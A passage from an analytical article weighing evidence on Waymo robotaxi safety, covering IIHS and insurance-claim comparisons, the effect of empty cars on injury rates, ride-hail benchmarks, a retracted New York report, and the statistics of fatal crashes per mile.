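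Teoh and colleagues consider the wider region a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it. It is also easier to define, and separating out county mileage would have required further assumptions. But the county is the better match for estimating how human drivers would have done on the streets Waymo used. Comparing IIHS's own Waymo rate of 0.31 with the county's police-reported rate of 3.98 gives a 92% reduction, without any adjustment for underreporting or for where in the city Waymo drives. Using the county instead of the region is therefore enough to bring the IIHS result into line with the hub's.

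Chance may also contribute. IIHS counted only five Waymo injury crashes in San Francisco. The Poisson interval for that count corresponds to a reduction between 43% and 92%, even against IIHS's lower human rate. The hub's 90% falls within that range.

IIHS's 35% reduction for crashes of all kinds is low even compared with its own injury result. A likely reason is the gap in California's records of property-damage crashes, though Scanlon and colleagues could not establish whether it affects San Francisco. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. Austin is the fairer comparison because Texas and California both have a $1,000 reporting threshold, while Arizona's is $300. If San Francisco had Austin's proportion, the human rate would be about 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 50%.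 But a dense city with many pedestrians may really have a higher share of injury crashes, so this correction could be too large. Using the county's police-reported rate of 5.86 as the human rate gives a 73% reduction.

### Do empty cars explain the injury results?

A human-driven car always has at least one person aboard who could be injured, while a robotaxi is often empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in IIHS's police-reportable crashes, 31 (48%) had no one aboard. Of those 31 crashes, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) with someone aboard. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias and one reason for the low injury rate.

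Jang tried to measure the effect of empty cars in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the 28% to 44% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of it. Jang measured how often a crash hurts someone, not how often the cars crash, so this does not mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's lower injury-crash rate.

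If every empty car had carried someone, and its crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes on IIHS's figures, and its reduction would have been 74% instead of 81%. On Jang's shares, it would have had 56% more, and the hub's 82% reduction would have been about 72%. These estimates are rough because trips with passengers differ from empty ones in route, time and speed, but they suggest that empty cars add around ten percentage points to Waymo's headline reduction in injury crashes.

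Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on who is aboard, fall by a similar amount. On the hub's current figures this holds up well. The reductions are both 82% overall, and in four of the five cities the airbag reduction is the larger of the two:

| City | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 77% fewer |
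| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 84% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | 92% fewer |

The injury and airbag reductions are both 82%, but this is partly a coincidence because only the injury benchmark is adjusted for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the injury reduction is about 74% and the airbag reduction is still 82%. If empty cars produced most of the apparent benefit, the injury reduction should be clearly larger than the airbag reduction, and it isn't. Pedestrians provide another test, because an empty car can injure them as easily as a full one, and Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark. The airbag data therefore show that Waymo's cars have far fewer forceful crashes. They don't rule out an effect of occupancy on the injury figure, and there is probably a moderate one.

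Putting fewer people at risk also benefits the public, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. Waymo answers that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% for crashes to increase, which it considers unrealistic. The margin is larger for trips that replace human driving. At an injury-crash rate 82% lower, a Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But when a Waymo trip replaces walking or a train ride, any crash on it is an additional one.

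### The mix of crashes

Most of *Where ADS Crashes Differ* is about what kinds of crashes driverless cars have. Answering that doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include companies that don't publish their miles. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the SGO narratives into the crash types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the mix of crash types in the two datasets for 2021 to 2024.

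Two differences between Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes held up under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of Waymo's crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The hub's figures also show a lower share of single-vehicle crashes for Waymo, at 1% of its injury crashes compared with 7% of those expected of human drivers.

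In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. IIHS counted two two-vehicle rear-end crashes in which a Waymo car hit the other vehicle and 13 in which it was hit, a similar ratio of 15 to 100. A low ratio could mean that a car rarely hits others or that others hit it often, so the ratio alone can't rule out harm from abrupt braking. IIHS's mileage-based rates are more useful here because they show that Waymo's cars both hit other vehicles and were hit less often per mile than human-driven cars.

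A different mix of crash types doesn't show whether the total number of crashes is higher or lower. Left-turn crashes could be a small share of a fleet's total because the fleet avoids them or because it has many crashes of other kinds. The model's crash types also matched the reports' structured data only 74% of the time, and those data offer no direct way to check the left-turn category. The model's classifications tended to follow the operators' accounts of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result. The model put too many driverless crashes in the single-vehicle category, so its errors there worked against the finding.

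IIHS and Jang both take their driverless crash data from the SGO, so their agreement isn't two separate confirmations. Insurance claims come from a different source.

### Insurance claims

The insurer Swiss Re has published two studies with Waymo that compare third-party liability claims, which other people file for damage or injury they blame on the insured driver. A driver who is rear-ended at a red light would not normally face such a claim, so the studies come closer than the hub to measuring the crashes a driver causes. The hub counts every crash regardless of fault.

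The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily-injury claims over that distance, and property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers. According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers grouped human claims by the policyholder's zip code and weighted each zip code by Waymo's mileage there. This matches location only approximately, because people also crash away from home. The researchers also didn't separate freeways from surface streets, which probably makes the human rate too low.

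In the larger study, which covers 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Waymo (2024) also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have driver aids such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. Those percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Newer technology therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

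The property-damage result appears to conflict with the 7.1-million-mile study, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage was close to the human estimate. Much of the difference comes from fault, since many of the crashes in that study were minor contacts in which someone else hit a Waymo. Using IIHS's coding, Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car the primary contributor in five of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly in five more, which is 0.1 to 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are the main contributor in about half of their 4.06 crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of causing crashes is 90% to 95% lower. This rough estimate is close to the result from the claims, which are a separate set of records.

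The claims studies are less independent than IIHS's. Waymo's Scanlon and Victor co-wrote the larger one, the mileage data come from Waymo, and outsiders can't recalculate the results without the insurer's private data. The first study has appeared in the journal *Heliyon*, while Waymo still lists the second as under peer review. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so a recent fleet may look slightly safer than it is unless the researchers allow the same time for claims against Waymo and against human drivers. Even so, the claims have a value that operator-written crash reports lack, because the people filing them have money at stake and no reason to make Waymo look safe.

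## Which human drivers are the right comparison, and what do the data say about deaths?

Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this choice by saying it shows how many crashes would be prevented if its cars took over some of the miles people drive now. Researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking the same way. A city that wants fewer injuries has good reason to accept this comparison, since a drunk driver's crash does as much harm as anyone else's.

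The average driver is a less useful standard for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, or for a regulator who thinks a machine should match a competent person. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that the average includes impaired drivers and old cars without the latest safety features. Other critics want Waymo compared with people who drive for a living.

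### Sober drivers and newer cars

In simulations, Waymo already compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. The company says it can't turn that model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, and no driver is always in it. Similarly, police note intoxication in crash reports, but the mileage data don't separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

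The missing mileage matters less than it might seem, because crash records alone set a lower limit on the sober rate:

sober drivers' rate = average rate × (1 − impaired share of crashed vehicles) ÷ (1 − impaired share of miles)

Excluding impaired drivers' miles from the benchmark can only raise its crash rate, so assuming they drove no miles gives the lowest rate that sober drivers could have. If impaired people drove a third of the vehicles in injury crashes, for example, the hub's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would fall to 2.51 at the lowest, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 73% lower. Impaired drivers would have to account for about 82% of those vehicles before Waymo's advantage could disappear. This bound is rough because police miss some impairment, and distraction is even harder to establish, but a sober-driver benchmark seems unlikely to reverse the injury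 result. Swiss Re's claims study found nearly the same reductions when it compared Waymo with recent models, so newer cars don't explain the result either.

### Uber drivers in San Francisco

Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. San Francisco is a partial exception because California requires ride-hail companies to report crashes and mileage to its Public Utilities Commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses those reports to compare Uber's drivers with automated cars in the city.

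| Driving in San Francisco | Million miles | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, 2020–2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2022–2023 | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, 2022–2023 | 0.73 | 44 | 60.5 |

Waymo's rate was 9% below Uber's, a difference of only one or two crashes. The Poisson interval for Waymo's rate runs from 7.7 to 23.6, and Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to show which was safer. They also warned that Waymo has to report every contact, while an Uber driver may not report a scrape to the company. Two earlier studies of leased ride-hail cars in the city, which Cruise had used as its benchmark, gave rates of 36 and 50 crashes per million miles. Estimates of the rate of all crashes therefore vary more than threefold depending on the source.

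Injuries make a better comparison, because both Uber and Waymo report alleged injuries whether or not the police were involved. About 24% of Uber's crashes involved an alleged injury, a rate of 3.7 such crashes per million miles. Waymo had none in its 995,000 miles, which would have about a 2.5% chance of happening at Uber's rate. The hub's current figure for San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 82% below Uber's, although Waymo's miles now extend beyond the city.

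Uber's injury rate may be overstated. The mileage covers only trips that began and ended in San Francisco, while the crash count covers every Uber crash in the city, including those on trips to or from elsewhere. The mileage also seems to omit driving between rides. New York's ride-hail cars drive 1.49 miles for every passenger mile, according to figures in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. If Uber's San Francisco mileage needed the same correction, its injury rate would be 2.5, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year for traffic.

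Ride-hail drivers are not obviously a stricter standard than average drivers. Chen and Shladover expected them to be at higher risk, because they tend to be younger, are more often male and drive longer hours. Uber's rate of 3.7 injury crashes per million miles is close to the 3.98 in San Francisco's police records for 2022. But the police figure leaves out unreported crashes, so Uber's drivers may have been somewhat safer than average.

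Waymo's reply is therefore fair for most cities and years, but ride-hail companies and robotaxi operators are partly responsible for the shortage of data. Uber's 2020 report was almost complete, while Lyft's was only 30% complete. A year later, both companies had redacted so much that only about 30% remained. Waymo and Cruise also asked the commission to redact most of what they submitted about their own services, and it agreed.

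### The retracted New York comparison

In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, an advocacy group, published a report on what robotaxis would do to New York City. They found that Waymo's national rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire fleet of taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. They said the city's for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than its average driver and argued that robotaxis should be at least as safe as the professionals they would replace. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury, though, was 67% lower than the for-hire fleet's.

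The less favorable finding depended on very few cases. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that Waymo had three of these crashes nationwide and the city's fleet had 16. A critique in City Journal gives the mileage as 220 million for Waymo since 2020 and 1.75 billion for the for-hire fleet in 2025. The resulting rates are 0.014 and 0.009 per million miles. With one fewer Waymo crash, they would have been nearly equal. The researchers' confidence intervals overlapped, and they acknowledged that Waymo's true rate might be comparable.

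Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* on July 28 that one of the three was a San Francisco crash in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light. That alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, because for-hire drivers also get into fatal crashes they did nothing to cause, but it shows that a count of three reveals little about the quality of the driving.

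More basically, City Journal found that the report used two different definitions of serious injury. For the for-hire fleet, it used the city taxi commission's "critical" category, which means an immediate threat to life or likely long-term disability. For all New York drivers, it used a broader category that includes concussions and fractures. The citywide figures had 3,188 serious or fatal crashes and 252 fatal ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The for-hire figures had 16 serious or fatal crashes and 15 fatal ones, which would mean that almost every serious crash was fatal. Applying the citywide ratio to the for-hire fleet would give about 190 serious or fatal crashes instead of 16, a rate roughly eight times Waymo's. That estimate is also imperfect, because Waymo counts injuries that police record as incapacitating, which may be a narrower category than New York's broad one.

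By August 7, the researchers had retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious and fatal for-hire crashes and in how its agencies define them. Open Plans now calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" on the report's web page, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, but still wants robotaxi companies to compare themselves with for-hire drivers before getting a license.

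The principle behind that demand still holds despite the retraction. If a robotaxi mostly replaces Uber trips, the change in injuries depends on how safely Uber's drivers drive. But the claim that these drivers are much safer than average has lost its main support. City Journal notes that in the report's figures, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than New York drivers in general, and yellow cabs had even more. The retraction also covers Waymo's 67% advantage on injury crashes, although that figure doesn't depend on the disputed severity category. The 67% figure also compares New York's streets with those of other cities, which Waymo cautioned against. San Francisco's Uber data remain the better evidence.

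### The dispute over deaths per mile

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, had raised a broader objection in Bloomberg on January 6. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) relied partly on a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had then driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes with one death each, or one death per 63.5 million miles. Zipper wrote that this death rate was higher than American drivers' rate.

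The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* identified two errors. Zipper had originally written that human drivers travel 123 million miles per death, but the correct figure is about 80 million. Bloomberg corrected this on January 20, which reduced Waymo's apparent death rate from nearly double the human rate to about 26% above it.

The correction did not fix the second error. The human figure divides all miles by all deaths, while the Waymo figure counts a whole death whenever a Waymo was involved in the crash. The same mismatch of units affected Cummings's comparison. The Argument estimated that human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles. Waymo's rate was about 12% lower than that, but with two crashes, the difference is far too small to mean anything.

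Zipper was right that the data on deaths were inconclusive, and Waymo's Trent Victor told him the same. But that doesn't support Zipper's further claim that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. Crashes are far more common than deaths, and IIHS later found that Waymo had many fewer crashes per mile.

### Dividing a death among the vehicles

Koopman prefers to split each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is one seventh of a death for the seven-vehicle San Francisco crash and one third for a three-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, which add up to just under 0.5 deaths. The shares for all vehicles in a crash add up to the number of people killed, so the result is directly comparable with the national figure of one death per 80 million miles.

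Waymo objects to fractional counting because it gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. A pedestrian's death would count as one if a Waymo were the only vehicle involved, but as one seventh if six other vehicles were also involved. Waymo also notes that the federal reports give only the worst injury in a crash, not how many people were hurt. Counting involvements avoids both problems, as long as the human rate is also based on involvements.

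| National human rate (illustrative) | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One fatal-crash involvement per 56 million miles | 4.8 | 2 |
| One death per 80 million miles, shared among vehicles | 3.4 | 0.48 |

The fractional count looks much better for Waymo, but a single crash could change it greatly. The count would triple if a Waymo killed one pedestrian in a crash involving no other vehicle.

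### The fatal crashes so far

News reports describe three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars with no one at the wheel. All three cars were empty, and in each crash another vehicle struck the person who died.

- **San Francisco, January 19, 2025:** A speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, killing one person and injuring seven. NBC Bay Area quoted Waymo as saying that its car was in standstill traffic when another vehicle, itself hit by the speeding car, struck it from behind.
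- **Tempe, September 14, 2025:** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another driver hit the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
- **Dallas, August 7, 2026:** A vehicle hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, as police told FOX 4 for *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The Waymo had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph, and police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

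Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after the June cutoff, in a city outside the hub's comparison. Koopman's method would count it as half a death, roughly doubling Waymo's total. The total could rise again, because Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* on November 16 that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries.

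These deaths belong in the comparison even though Waymo wasn't to blame, because the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver wasn't at fault. Excluding them would be fair only if researchers also excluded such crashes from the human rate.

### How many miles would be enough?

At the national rate of one involvement per 56 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 4.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo was in two, which is 59% fewer. But if Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, two or fewer would still occur about 14% of the time. The 95% interval runs from a 95% reduction to a 49% increase, so the difference is not statistically significant. A count of one would also have fallen just short of significance on the usual two-sided test.

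The national rate is only illustrative because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. In San Francisco, the 2022 police data show 34 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes over 862 million surface-street miles, or one per 25 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about 3.3 fatal crashes over its 82.4 million miles in the area, compared with the one that occurred. This comparison favors Waymo more than the national one does, but it is still inconclusive. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will report that outcome separately once it has driven enough miles.

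The mileage needed to show a difference depends on how large the real difference is. If Waymo continued to have one fatal crash per 136 million miles, it would have five after about 680 million miles. The national rate would predict 12 over that distance, and the difference would be statistically significant. If Waymo's true rate were only 20% below the human rate, showing the difference would typically take more than 4 billion miles.

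Koopman once calculated that Waymo needed about 300 million miles without a death to match a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and Koopman expected this to take about 20 years. The fleet has grown much faster than that estimate implied, but its first fatal crash came before it had driven 60 million miles. Koopman's more recent estimate, quoted by Zipper, is that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

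Software updates complicate any such total. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since new software could be much safer or more dangerous than the old. Waymo replies that it tests each update before release, and that dividing the miles into smaller portions weakens the statistics. The problem would be severe for deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.8 fatal crashes over that distance. Even if one version of the software drove all those miles without a fatal crash, the difference from human drivers would not be statistically significant.

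### What serious injuries reveal about deaths

Because deaths are so rare, The Argument relies on more common outcomes, including serious injuries and airbag deployments. This is reasonable because speeding, intoxication and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid all three. A fleet with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes would probably kill fewer people too. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted their software for the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the same conclusion, though they depend on Waymo's own simulation.

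The reduction in deaths could be much smaller than 95%. Two of Waymo's three serious-injury-or-worse crashes were fatal. If Waymo's fatal crash rate were 95% below the national rate, we would expect 0.25 fatal crashes over this distance, and the chance of two or more would be less than 3%. That calculation uses an illustrative rate and very few cases, so the two fatal crashes may be bad luck. It is also plausible that deaths are harder to prevent than injuries, because even a careful driver can do little when someone else hits stopped traffic at 98 mph. Once a car no longer causes crashes itself, crashes like that may make up a larger share of deaths than of injuries.

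Lower seat belt use could also weaken the link between injuries and deaths. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineering professor, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers may buckle up less often, which would make severe crashes deadlier. Waymo requires riders to wear seat belts, and none of the three people killed so far was riding in one of its cars.
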